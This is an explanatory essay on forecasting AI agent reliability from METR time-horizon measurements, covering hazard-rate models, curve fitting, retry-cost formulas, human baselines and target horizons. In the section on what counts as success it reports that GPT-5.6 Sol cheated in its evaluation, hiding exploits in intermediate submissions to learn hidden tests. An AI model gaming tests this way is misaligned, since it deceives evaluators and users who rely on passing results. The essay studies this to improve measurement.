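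Such a curve would arise if a task were a long chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the probability of success, so an AI with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work. The model also explains why the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons had grown at the same pace, since halving the hazard rate doubles both.

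Ord calculated that if the task length AI can handle doubles every seven months, the rate then current, AI reaches 80 percent success on a task of any given length about one year after it reaches 50 percent. It reaches 90 percent about two years after the 50 percent date, 99 percent after four and 99.9 percent after six. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate adds about two years because, under the formula, it requires a task about a tenth as long, and task length takes 3.3 doublings, or 23 months, to grow tenfold.

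With a four-month doubling time, an extra nine takes only 13 months on an exponential curve. On the log-logistic curve for Opus 4.6, it takes 5.5 doublings, or 22 months. The rule of two years per nine still roughly holds for this model, but only because a faster trend and a flatter curve happen to offset each other.

The evidence for a constant hazard was modest. Ord compared exponential curves with METR's curves for six agents, judged that both fitted about equally well overall, and asked for a formal statistical test. The main argument for the exponential was simplicity, since it has one parameter and the log-logistic has two. Humans already seemed to follow a different pattern. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would predict about 6 percent.

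In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. If the curve's shape parameter, κ, is below 1, the hazard (the rate of failure among attempts that haven't yet failed) falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every AI. According to Zhao, it was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AIs and about 0.37 for humans. Newer AIs had a lower overall hazard but about the same κ.

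Within weeks, these results led Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not settle the matter, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well.

With the 50% horizon held fixed, a falling hazard raises success rates on tasks longer than that horizon but delays the date for high reliability. A smaller κ means that more of the failures happen on short tasks, so the 99% horizon is shorter. At a κ of 0.6, which Ord takes as typical, the 50% horizon is about 1,200 times the 99% horizon, compared with 69 times under a constant hazard. With a seven-month doubling time, this lengthens Ord's four-year wait for 99% success to nearly six years.

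The Weibull and log-logistic curves fit the data about equally well, though the log-logistic fits slightly better. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, so the Weibull puts a 99% milestone 17 months later if the horizon doubles every four months. Ord considered the Weibull slightly more plausible before taking the data into account, but called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

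The two curves differ much less for Opus 4.6. Undoing the noise adjustments in METR's March note gives a Weibull 50% horizon of about 11 hours and an 80% horizon of about 68 minutes, almost the same ratio as in the log-logistic fit. When the two curves match at 50 and 80 percent, their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 2.6, which moves the date by less than six months. A twentyfold difference at 99 percent probably means that the fitted curves already differed at 80 percent, where data can help choose between them.

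### Why horizon curves cannot reveal the hazard

The argument from falling hazards has a flaw that Ord had noted in a 2025 footnote. METR's curve combines many different tasks, each observed at only one length. Suppose that an AI has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its average success rate is then 72 percent on one-hour tasks and 29 percent on eight-hour tasks, whereas a constant hazard inferred from the one-hour tasks would predict only 7 percent at eight hours. The hazard appears to fall in the combined curve, even though it is constant on every individual task.

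Zhao turned this into a proof in November 2026. In the model, every task has a fixed difficulty multiplier Z, and the probability of success is

```
p = exp(−Z · (t/s)^k)
```

where t is the task's length in human time, s is a scale and k is the Weibull shape within a single task. A k below 1 means that the hazard falls during the task, and a k above 1 means that it rises. Averaging over the spread of Z gives the horizon curve that METR observes. Zhao showed that a log-logistic horizon curve with slope β can come from any k greater than or equal to β. In the same way, a Weibull horizon curve with shape κ can come from any k greater than or equal to κ.

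The horizon curve thus sets a lower limit on k but no upper limit. With a β of about 0.6, the curve for Opus 4.6 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard, and so are Hamilton's values of κ below 1. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, yet the fitted κ was 0.53. More data of the same kind would not settle which it is, because tasks with different hazards can produce exactly the same curve.

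Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information, because k can be calculated from the distance between the single-success and double-success curves. In this model, two successes in a row have probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), which equals the probability of one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the hazard is constant (k = 1), succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If k is 2, it is as hard as succeeding once at a task of about 85 minutes.

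Zhao applied this to METR's repeated runs and estimated 1/k, which is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it rises and above 1 if it falls. No AI had a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1, so the runs provide no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. For the five strongest AIs on the older suite, the interval was entirely below 1, even when Zhao compared only attempts from separate batches. The estimate for Opus 4.6 on the newer suite was 0.53, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.93, but the interval reached 1.05 when Zhao compared only attempts from separate batches.

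The results on the newer suite also depend on where the task lengths came from. Nine of the ten strongest AIs had intervals below 1 when Zhao used all tasks, but none did when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed with people. The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore weaker than the older suite's result suggests.

Zhao has to assume that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, that attempts at a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, that any effect of difficulty on which tasks METR reran did not vary with length, and that the horizon curve is log-logistic. Interpreting k as describing what happens during a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. Without that assumption, a k above 1 could mean that difficulty grows faster than human time. Settling the question would require cutting the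 same task off at several lengths and running each version repeatedly.

Other tests of long tasks give mixed evidence. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analysed 23,392 attempts by ten AI models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8 percent of short tasks but only 22 percent of tasks four times as long, below the 33 percent that a constant hazard predicts. But the average over all ten models fell from 76 percent on short tasks to 50 percent on long ones, above the 34 percent that a constant hazard applied to that average predicts. Averaging strong and weak models explains some of the difference. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making long series of decisions, reports that the hazard accelerates and advises companies to plan for less than the constant-hazard estimate.

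The hazard debate matters less for the forecast date than it first appears. A forecaster interested in marginal success reads the date from the combined curve, whatever happens within each task. Rising, constant and falling hazards can all produce the same combined curve, so a forecaster who knew the hazard still could not determine how that curve behaves at 99 percent. Ord prefers the Weibull on grounds of plausibility, but that reason is much weaker here because a simple failure process within each task need not produce a simple curve across tasks.

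### Which curve predicts best

The other way to choose a curve is to see which fits the data best. In a March 2026 note for METR, Barry compared about a dozen methods, including Weibull and Cauchy curves, a log-logistic curve with a 99.5 percent ceiling, and several smoothing methods that assume no particular shape.

The main weakness of METR's own curve is at its easy end. The log-logistic predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. Maximum-likelihood fitting penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A failure lowers the log-likelihood more than twice as much if the curve predicted 99.9 percent success as if it predicted 95 percent. Flattening the whole curve can reduce this penalty by lowering the predicted success rate on short tasks, but it also raises the predicted rate on long ones. This tends to lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% horizon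 of strong models. The suite has no tasks above 30 hours, so there is little data on long tasks to prevent the flattening.

Barry demonstrated the effect by changing every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The altered record is strictly better, yet the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon rose from 70 minutes to over two hours. With a four-month doubling time, the date for 50 percent success on one-month tasks moves less than two months later, and the date for 80 percent moves about three months earlier. Extending the steeper curve to 99 percent gives a lag of about 29 months instead of 44.

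That last figure should be treated with caution because it leaves out failures on easy tasks. Leaving them out makes sense when estimating the 50% horizon, because they distort it, but they are the most direct evidence available about the 99% horizon. An AI that fails 3 percent of trivial tasks has no 99% horizon, no matter how steep its curve becomes when those failures are removed.

Failures on the longest tasks can also distort the fit. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted on LessWrong, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. There were only six tasks lasting two to four hours, and the model solved none of them, which pulled the fitted curve down at shorter lengths.

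The fitting error that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had flattened the curves further. The software was fitting each AI's curve by maximizing

```
C · (weighted log-likelihood) − β²,   with C = 10
```

The second term is a regularization penalty, a standard way to keep estimates from becoming extreme. It favors a flat curve, which METR had no good reason to prefer. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong AIs and lowered those of weak ones, and removing it reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The software still contains the penalty, but METR set C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

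The alternative curves that lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent also raised their 80% horizons by up to 100 percent. At a four-month doubling time, the lower 50% horizons delay the date for 50 percent success by up to about two and a half months, and the higher 80% horizons bring the date for 80 percent success forward by up to four months. With both changes at their maximum, the lag between the two dates for Opus 4.6 would fall from 13 months to about 7. These changes are mostly within METR's confidence intervals, and Barry thinks the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

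Barry compared the curves' predictions by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and scoring its forecasts for the missing family. The shared-slope fit scored best. The Weibull, the ordinary log-logistic and the version with a 99.5 percent ceiling came next, with similar scores. We therefore can't tell from METR's data whether AI success has a ceiling just below 100 percent, though such a ceiling could determine whether a 99 percent date exists.

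The shared slope has a large effect on the forecast. METR gives its horizons for Opus 4.6 only after a noise adjustment of 6 percent. Reversing that adjustment gives a 50% horizon of 8 hours 21 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 36 minutes. The ratio between them is 5.2, about half the ratio of the separate fit. With a four-month doubling time, the dates for one-month tasks are:

| Required success | Separate slope | Shared slope |
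|---|---|---|
| 50% | May 2027 | July 2027 |
| 80% | June 2028 | end of April 2028 |
| 95% | September 2029 | March 2029 |
| 99% | January 2031 | March 2030 |

The lag between 50 and 80 percent success falls from a little over 13 months to between 9 and 10, and the lag between 50 and 99 percent falls from 44 months to 32. Replacing the log-logistic with a Weibull that has the same ratio of 5.2 adds only about four months to the 99 percent lag. Among these curves, the slope therefore affects the lag more than the formula does, unless there is a ceiling or a very thick tail.

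*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) went further and replaced the formula with isotonic regression, which requires only that success never rises as tasks get longer. On 18 AI models, it had an 8 percent lower squared error than METR's curve in cross-validation. The 50 and 80 percent horizons were much closer together, at 1.8 and 1.1 hours for GPT-5 and 6.2 and 1.7 hours for GPT-5.2. If those ratios are right, and assuming a four-month doubling time, the lag from 50 to 80 percent success is only about three months for GPT-5 and seven to eight months for GPT-5.2.

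These short lags are less certain than the shared-slope result. Barry also tried isotonic regression, and it was not among the best predictors when whole families of tasks were left out of the fit. Flexible curves can have an advantage when the training data includes tasks closely related to the test task, and Gulyas does not report separating the families. An isotonic curve also gives no formula for extrapolating beyond the data, so it cannot provide a 99% horizon where there are too few observations.

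The doubling time depends much less on which curve is fitted. Gulyas found that the 50% horizon doubled every 121 days with METR's curve and every 130 days with isotonic regression. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee fitted a deliberately crude curve and still found exponential growth.

### What it would take to measure a 99% horizon

METR does not publish 99 percent horizons. METR (2026), a January note by Thomas Kwa, estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, which is more than METR's entire suite contains. That estimate is plausible because an AI with a true success rate of 99 percent has only a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent tasks without a failure. Showing a higher rate would therefore take a perfect score on at least about 300 tasks.

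Repeating the same tasks does not solve the problem. A reply in *George Adams's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, considers testing GPT-5.1 on about 40 one-minute tasks, 25 times each. The model would probably pass all 1,000 attempts, because none of the 40 tasks happens to contain whatever would make it fail. Passing 40 different tasks rules out only success rates below about 93 percent.

The tasks would also have to be almost flawless. If 2 percent of them are broken or unfairly scored, no AI can score above 98 percent, and METR would have to estimate every AI's 99% horizon as zero. The curve with a 98 percent ceiling would then fit perfectly and give a date of "never", but because of flawed tasks rather than a limit on AI ability. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, one reader fitted a curve to success rates averaged over AI models, with the ceiling estimated from the data.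 With METR's shortest tasks included, the ceiling was slightly above 100 percent. Without them it was 70 percent, which would rule out even an 80% date.

A real ceiling is still possible. Barry chose 99.5% after seeing research estimating that people fail at trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 times. On that evidence, people may barely have a 99% horizon. An AI's ceiling could also rise as models improve, and the 99% date would then depend on how fast it rises, which a trend in 50% horizons does not measure.

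Even without a ceiling, a forecaster has to assume, as METR does, that the 99% horizon grows about as fast as the 50% horizon. *Improved visualizations of METR time horizons paper*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar assumption to extend METR's chart to 95 and 99 percent. The assumption rests on the agreement between the 50% and 80% trends, which is weaker evidence than it looks because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. METR cautions that its 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate. Better performance on long tasks can even lower the 80% horizon.

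Taken at face value, the separate slopes contradict the assumption of parallel growth. Applying the log-logistic formula to Zhao's estimates for the newer suite gives a 99% horizon of about 70 seconds for o3 (April 2025), 44 seconds for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 20 seconds for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Across the ten strongest AIs, the values range from 20 seconds to a little over two minutes and show no upward trend. If this lack of growth were real, AIs would not be getting closer to 99% reliability, and adding a fixed lag to the 50% date would be a mistake.

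The more likely explanation is noise in the slopes, which a 99 percent horizon magnifies. A shared slope removes this noise, but it also forces all the horizons to grow at the same rate, so it can't be evidence that they do. March 2030 is defensible as the 99 percent date for one-month tasks only as a conditional estimate, which assumes a four-month doubling time, a shared slope, no ceiling below 99 percent, and a log-logistic curve that keeps its shape at success rates METR has never been able to measure.

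## What should count as success, and how often must it happen?

The success rate that a forecast should require depends on how much harm a failure does. On a one-month programming task, an AI that succeeds 15 percent of the time can be cheaper than a person if someone catches every failure. If a few failures go unnoticed and do serious damage, it may have to succeed 98 percent of the time. Under METR's success curve for Opus 4.6 and a four-month doubling time, AI met the lower requirement by February 2026 and would meet the higher one in July 2030.

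### Why METR uses 50 percent

METR chose 50% as its main threshold because, as Ord explains, it is the easiest level to estimate robustly. A hundred attempts at tasks near the 50% horizon produce about fifty failures, so a few wrongly scored attempts barely matter. Near the 95% horizon they produce about five, and two broken tasks could change the result. But forecasters can't infer from this ease of measurement whether AI that succeeds half the time is useful for anything.

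Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that AI capable of one-month tasks, even at 50 percent reliability, would transform society and perhaps be able to cause catastrophic harm. A forecast meant to warn of such harm can reasonably use a low success rate, because an attacker can often fail and try again. The case for a low rate is weaker for ordinary work, where whoever uses the AI also has to deal with its failures.

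In May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to alarm over METR's result for Mythos Preview with *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, which called 50 percent success an arbitrary and low bar. He argued that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80 or 95 percent success, and that a graph based on 50 percent success does not address reliable performance at all. He is probably right about the room at 80 percent, since the 80 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 was only about 70 minutes. But calling the threshold arbitrary is unfair, because METR chose it for statistical reasons. His claim about reliability also goes too far. Up to o3, 80 percent horizons grew as fast as 50 percent horizons, so a rising 50 percent horizon was also evidence of growing reliability on tasks of any fixed length.

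Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the tasks as well as the threshold. He thinks people overinterpret even the 80 percent figures, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and he notes that no model in the original study topped 30 percent on the messier half of them. That 30 percent ceiling can't apply to short tasks, because Kwa and colleagues report that success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. Messiness still lowered success, by about 8 points for each additional factor among the 16 METR counted, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. At a four-month doubling time, making up 8 points near the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 takes about three months.

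In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa warned that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI. Tasks that demand reliability and are hard to verify are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take more human work to fix.

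Some of the other limitations Kwa lists move dates by more than raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent does. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work, which puts the same target 21 to 27 months later if horizons double every four months. At that rate, the two ends of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5, 1 hour 49 minutes and 20 hours 25 minutes, are 14 months apart. Averaging the human times with an arithmetic mean instead of a geometric one has a much smaller effect. It would lengthen tasks by about 25 percent, which shifts dates by a little over a month.

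Kwa also mentions that he can't explain why the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's collection of freelance programming jobs, did not correlate with AI success. Price should roughly track the hours of work, and if success doesn't fall as tasks get longer, there is no horizon to extrapolate. Kwa still stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the extrapolation that puts a one-month horizon in 2030.

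### When a low success rate is enough

A commenter on Marcus's post observed that AI that succeeds 50 percent of the time is valuable to a researcher who checks every result and keeps the good ones, but disastrous for a company that sends the results straight to customers. A short calculation gives the success rate that each use requires.

Suppose that one attempt costs c, checking it costs v, and a human would charge H for the task. The user keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. If the check catches every failure and attempts succeed independently with probability p, the user needs 1/p attempts on average. Retrying is then cheaper than hiring the human when

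```
(c + v)/p < H,   that is, when   p > (c + v)/H
```

Kwa and colleagues value human work at $143.61 an hour, based on the pay of a mid-level Google engineer, so H is about $24,000 for a one-month programming task. More than 80 percent of successful AI runs in their study cost less than a tenth of the human price, so $2,400 is a cautious figure for c. If a good set of tests lets an engineer check the result in a day, v is about $1,150. The required success rate is then 15 percent.

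Opus 4.6's curve predicts 17 percent success on such tasks. That extrapolation is uncertain, but 17 percent is already enough, about 15 months before the date for 50 percent success. With METR's shared slope, the curve predicts only 7 percent, and the date when the success rate is high enough moves to July 2026.

The required success rate depends heavily on how long checking takes. If the review takes a week instead of a day, the rate rises to 34 percent, which AI reaches at the end of October 2026. Short tasks require an even higher rate. When METR tested AI on its own code fixes, maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to judge each attempt. For a fix that a maintainer can make in five minutes, the AI would have to succeed 70 percent of the time even if running it were free. Contractors took eight minutes per check, longer than the maintainer would need to make the fix. The required success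 rate therefore falls as tasks get longer, provided that checking time grows more slowly than working time. Kwa's warning about more complicated failures is a reason to doubt that checking time will always grow more slowly.

The required success rate also depends on which human the AI replaces, because METR's task lengths are based on how long newcomers to a project take. If someone who knows the project could do the one-month task in a fifth of the time, H falls to $4,800 and the required success rate rises to 74 percent, which moves the date to March 2028. If that person is seven times faster than a newcomer, the AI isn't worth using at any success rate. On METR's own small fixes, people who knew the project were 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers, but the gap is probably smaller on long tasks, because a newcomer has time to learn the project.

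One participant in the forum discussion that Adams started argues that most tasks in AI research and development don't need much reliability. The formula supports this for experiments that take few resources to run and fail obviously, but not for an experiment with a hidden flaw that leads researchers to the wrong conclusion.

### When failures slip through

Suppose that the reviewer accepts every success but also misses a share u of the failures, and that each faulty result causes a loss L. The reviewer accepts an attempt with probability a = p + (1 − p)u. Reaching an accepted result costs (c + v)/a on average, and the chance that it is faulty is (1 − p)u/a. Requiring the total expected cost, losses included, to stay below H gives

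```
p > (c + v + u(L − H)) / (H + u(L − H))
```

When u = 0, this is the earlier rule. If the one-month task is a payment system, the reviewer misses one failure in ten, and a faulty system costs its owner $1 million, the required success rate rises from 15 to 83 percent and the crossing date moves to the end of August 2028. If the loss is $10 million, the required rate is 98 percent, the same figure as Kwa's, and the crossing date is July 2030.

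Retrying makes hidden failures more dangerous because each attempt is another chance for a bad result to pass review. With a 15 percent success rate and the same reviewer, 36 percent of accepted systems would be faulty.

METR's suite has very few tasks in which a single mistake has serious consequences, so even a well-measured 98% horizon on that suite might not apply to work where one error can do serious harm.

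### When the same task fails every time

Retrying also helps much less if attempts are not independent. One of METR's code fixes, adding simple comments to ten Python files, took maintainers less than five minutes, but the AI models failed in all 30 runs. Checking all 30 at the maintainers' average speed would take an hour and 45 minutes.

Suppose one-month tasks split into thirds, as METR found for tasks near GPT-5's horizon, so that AI always solves one third, never solves another and has even odds on the rest. The overall success rate is 50 percent, but the next attempt has only a 17 percent chance of working after one failure and a 10 percent chance after two. If the required rate is 15 percent, the user should try a second time, then hire a human if that fails too. The expected cost is about $15,300, or 64 percent of the human's price. If attempts were independent, it would be $7,100,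 or 30 percent.

Repeated failure on the same tasks reduces how much the AI saves, but doesn't change the success rate at which it starts to save money. A user who tries the AI once on each task and gives any failed task to a human spends c + v + (1 − p)H per task on average, which is less than H exactly when p exceeds (c + v)/H.

### Measuring AI against people

All these calculations assume that the human never fails. If a human delivers a faulty payment system one time in a hundred, the required success rate in the $1 million case falls from 83 to 77 percent. People also fail more often on longer tasks, which suggests replacing the fixed percentage with the human success rate at each task length.

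*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on LessWrong, does this with the attempts of METR's human testers. It fits the same kind of success curve to the testers as METR fits to each AI, and defines the human-relative horizon t* as the task length at which the two curves cross:

```
ln t* = (β_AI · ln h_AI − β_human · ln h_human) / (β_AI − β_human)
```

Here h_AI and h_human are the 50% horizons, 137 minutes for GPT-5 and 98 minutes for the testers, so GPT-5 is already ahead at that success rate. But the testers' success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and it overtakes GPT-5's for tasks of about 4.5 hours.

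By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The post projects a one-month horizon for December 2026 by this measure and November 2030 by the 50% measure. Both dates seem to assume a calendar month of 720 hours, because the post's 3% human success rate for one month fits that length on its curve. For a work-month, the same trends would give roughly August 2026 and September 2029.

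Much of the difference in speed comes from the slopes of the curves. If all AIs share one slope, the crossing point grows β_AI/(β_AI − β_human) times as fast as the 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale. This ratio is nearly three with the shared slope for METR's newer suite, even though both growth rates reflect the same growth in the AIs' underlying ability.

The date depends heavily on the human curve. METR's testers succeeded on about 22 percent of 16-hour tasks, according to the fit. The post also tries stronger hypothetical testers, who succeed on 50 or 80 percent of such tasks. Extending these three curves to a work-month, and starting from Opus 4.6 with a four-month doubling time, gives:

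| Human success at 16 hours | Human success at one work-month | AI matches it on one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (fitted to METR's testers) | 7% | before February 2026 |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 30% | September 2026 |
| 80% (hypothetical) | 73% | March 2028 |

A human-relative horizon thus still requires choosing a success rate, but that choice now depends on how well people perform on tasks that METR has never asked them to do.

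An individual model's human-relative horizon can be very unstable. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 444 billion minutes against METR's testers, but 35.9 minutes against the hypothetical testers who succeed on half of the 16-hour tasks. Its slope is almost the same as the human slope, so the denominator in the formula is close to zero and a small error changes the horizon enormously. The post warns against taking the larger figure literally.

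It nevertheless treats the convergence of slopes as evidence of a superexponential trend. On that trend, AI would surpass METR's testers at every task length in September 2026 and the strongest hypothetical testers in April 2027. A commenter objected that slopes had shown no consistent trend before Opus 4.5. The author replied that the trend was statistically significant among OpenAI's models, but conceded that it became significant across all companies only with Opus 4.5. Since a common slope predicts METR's data better than separate slopes, the convergence may be mostly noise. Failures on easy tasks can also flatten a slope, which would make an AI look more human on long tasks because it does worse on short ones.

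The human data are also weak. METR's testers had a measured horizon of 98 minutes, although one might expect about eight hours, since METR paid them for up to that long per task. Kwa and colleagues think the measured figure is artificially low. Bonuses for successful attempts encouraged testers to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task likely to pay more. Other testers lacked the necessary expertise or stopped for no clear reason.

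Witkin suspects testers had the opposite incentive. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for speed, so most testers could earn more by working slowly. Both complaints could be right, because slow work makes tasks look longer, while early quitting makes people look less reliable. METR also ignores failed attempts when it calculates task lengths, which probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are. It's unclear from the data which effect is largest, because there are only about three successful attempts per task, from people METR found mainly through its staff's professional contacts.

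Ord points out another reason to doubt the slope of the human curve, on which the crossing point depends. METR fits a separate curve to each AI but pools people of different abilities, which can flatten the combined curve just as mixing easy and hard tasks does.

Witkin quotes METR's own researchers as saying that people mostly attempt tasks that they and their employers are very confident they can complete. An employer deciding whether to replace a suitable specialist with AI should therefore compare it with someone who rarely fails, which makes the March 2028 row of the table more relevant than the other two.

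### What counts as a success

A success rate depends on what counts as a success. Kwa and colleagues tried giving partial credit instead of a pass or a fail, which raised the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. If horizons double every four months, that almost doubling moves the forecast date almost four months earlier. They consider the higher figure an overstatement, because an average score of one half is easier to reach than human-level performance on half of the attempts.

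Human review can push the date the other way. In follow-up work, METR found that AI performance drops substantially when reviewers assess the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. However, the reviewers have to know the project. On METR's own code fixes, different maintainers' scores correlated at about 90 percent, but contractors' scores correlated at only 50 to 60 percent.

The largest effect so far comes from the cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol's June 2026 evaluation. METR (2026) counted strategies that the task forbids as cheating, as well as the exploitation of bugs. In some attempts the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the 50% horizon under three scoring rules, none of which gives a figure it considers robust:

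| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | One-month crossing, D = 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | October 2027 |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | November 2026 |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given | already passed |

The crossing dates count from METR's post of 26 June. The lowest and highest horizons are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is about 18 months if the doubling time is four months and 32 months if it is seven. Either gap is longer than the 13 to 14 months between 50 and 80 percent success for Opus 4.6.

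According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the standard rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6, while the most generous rule gives it a horizon of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. On a four-month trend from Opus 4.6, the best models of late June would have had a horizon between the two, at about 27 hours. METR inferred from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, which makes the 270-hour figure hard to believe as a measure of honest work.

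The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, suits a forecast of useful work, because an employer who asks for a working program gains nothing from one that only passes the tests. It may underestimate ability, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been the most informative. The amount of cheating also depends on how the tasks and prompts are worded, so the horizon under any of these rules could change even if the model stayed the same.

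METR's standard rule works only for cheating that its reviewers find. They use language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, and several people review the flagged ones before METR publishes a horizon. Any cheating they miss counts as a success and makes the forecast date earlier. In the retry calculation, missed cheating is a failure that passes the check. If a user retries until the tests pass, each retry gives the AI another chance to produce such a failure.

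## How long a task stands for transformative capability?

Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons have chosen targets from one work-month to 125 work-years. Starting from Opus 4.6, with its 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, the waits are:

| Target horizon | Doublings | Wait if D = 4 months | Wait if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 15 months (May 2027) | 27 months (spring 2028) |
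| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 30 months (July 2028) | 52 months (May 2030) |
| 125 work-years | 14.4 | 57 months (November 2030) | 100 months (June 2034) |

The longest target is 1,500 times the shortest, but the wait for it is less than four times as long because the wait grows with the logarithm of the target. The two waits still differ by three and a half years if horizons double every four months, and by a little over six years if they double every seven.

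### Where the one-month target comes from

The idea of measuring artificial general intelligence (AGI) by task length is older than METR's data. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposed replacing a single AGI threshold with a scale, in which a "t-AGI" is a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI can answer trivia questions and recognize objects in pictures. A one-hour AGI can sit exams and diagnose patients, and a one-day AGI can develop new apps and negotiate business deals. A one-month AGI can found a startup, write an operating system or make a scientific discovery. A one-year AGI beats people at basically everything, because even much longer projects can almost always be split into parts that can be done without understanding the whole.

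If horizons double every four months, raising the target from an eight-hour day to a work-month delays the projected date by 18 months, and raising it again to a work-year delays it by another 14.

Ngo attached no success rate to these levels, since the test is whether the AI does better than the experts. Kwa and colleagues borrowed the one-month level and required 50 percent success. They chose one month first because of Ngo's list of what a one-month AGI could do. The second reason was that new employees start to be worth their pay after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the context of a job as they do. The second reason would also support other targets, because the source cited for onboarding times gives a range from a few weeks to more than a year.

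Kwa and colleagues specify that they forecast a one-month horizon on software tasks, which is a weaker achievement than one-month AGI. In a 2023 comment, Ngo guessed that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, a doubling time of 5.4 months, and allowed that the pace could be off by a factor of two. A work-month is about 600,000 seconds, so starting from the one-second AGI that Ngo thought existed at the time, one-month AGI would arrive around the beginning of 2032. That is later than METR's central estimate of mid-2029 for the software horizon, even though Ngo assumed faster growth, because Ngo started from a much shorter horizon. On software tasks, METR measured a horizon of nearly nine minutes for a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, about 500 times what Ngo credited AI with across most cognitive tasks.

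A commenter on Ngo's post doubted that one duration could stand for one level of difficulty. Summarizing a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month. The commenter expected AI to manage the summary soon, but thought language models would never be able to do the research. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but predicted that it would master them closer together in time than people would otherwise expect. If the commenter is right, the date of "one-month AI" depends mostly on which one-month tasks the forecaster has in mind.

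### How long a horizon does automated programming need?

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates the timing for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progresses very fast. Its milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5 percent of its computing budget. Lifland and Jurkovic both require 80 percent success, but they disagree widely about the target horizon.

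Eli Lifland's median estimate is that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 10 work-years on METR's suite, with an 80% confidence interval from one month to 1,200 years. He started from real work, timed with the best engineers under strong incentives, where he thinks the required horizon is about six months. He thinks the target on METR's suite should be higher because the suite leaves out some difficulties of real work, above all poor feedback, and because METR's testers are slower than the best engineers, since they are new to each project and not always experts. Some of METR's scoring rules are harsher than real life, which is a reason to lower the target. On balance he multiplied it by 20, which moves the date 17 months later if D is four months. His interval spans nearly 14 doublings, or 4.6 years at the same pace.

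Nikola Jurkovic's median estimate is about 1.5 work-months, with an interval from 16 hours to two work-years. He notes that METR's testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outperform people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reaches a month. He thinks an AI with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues.

The two medians are 6.3 doublings apart, or 25 months if D is four months. Both men's simulations still gave a median date in 2027, partly because they put a lot of weight on superexponential growth, under which a more distant target adds little time.

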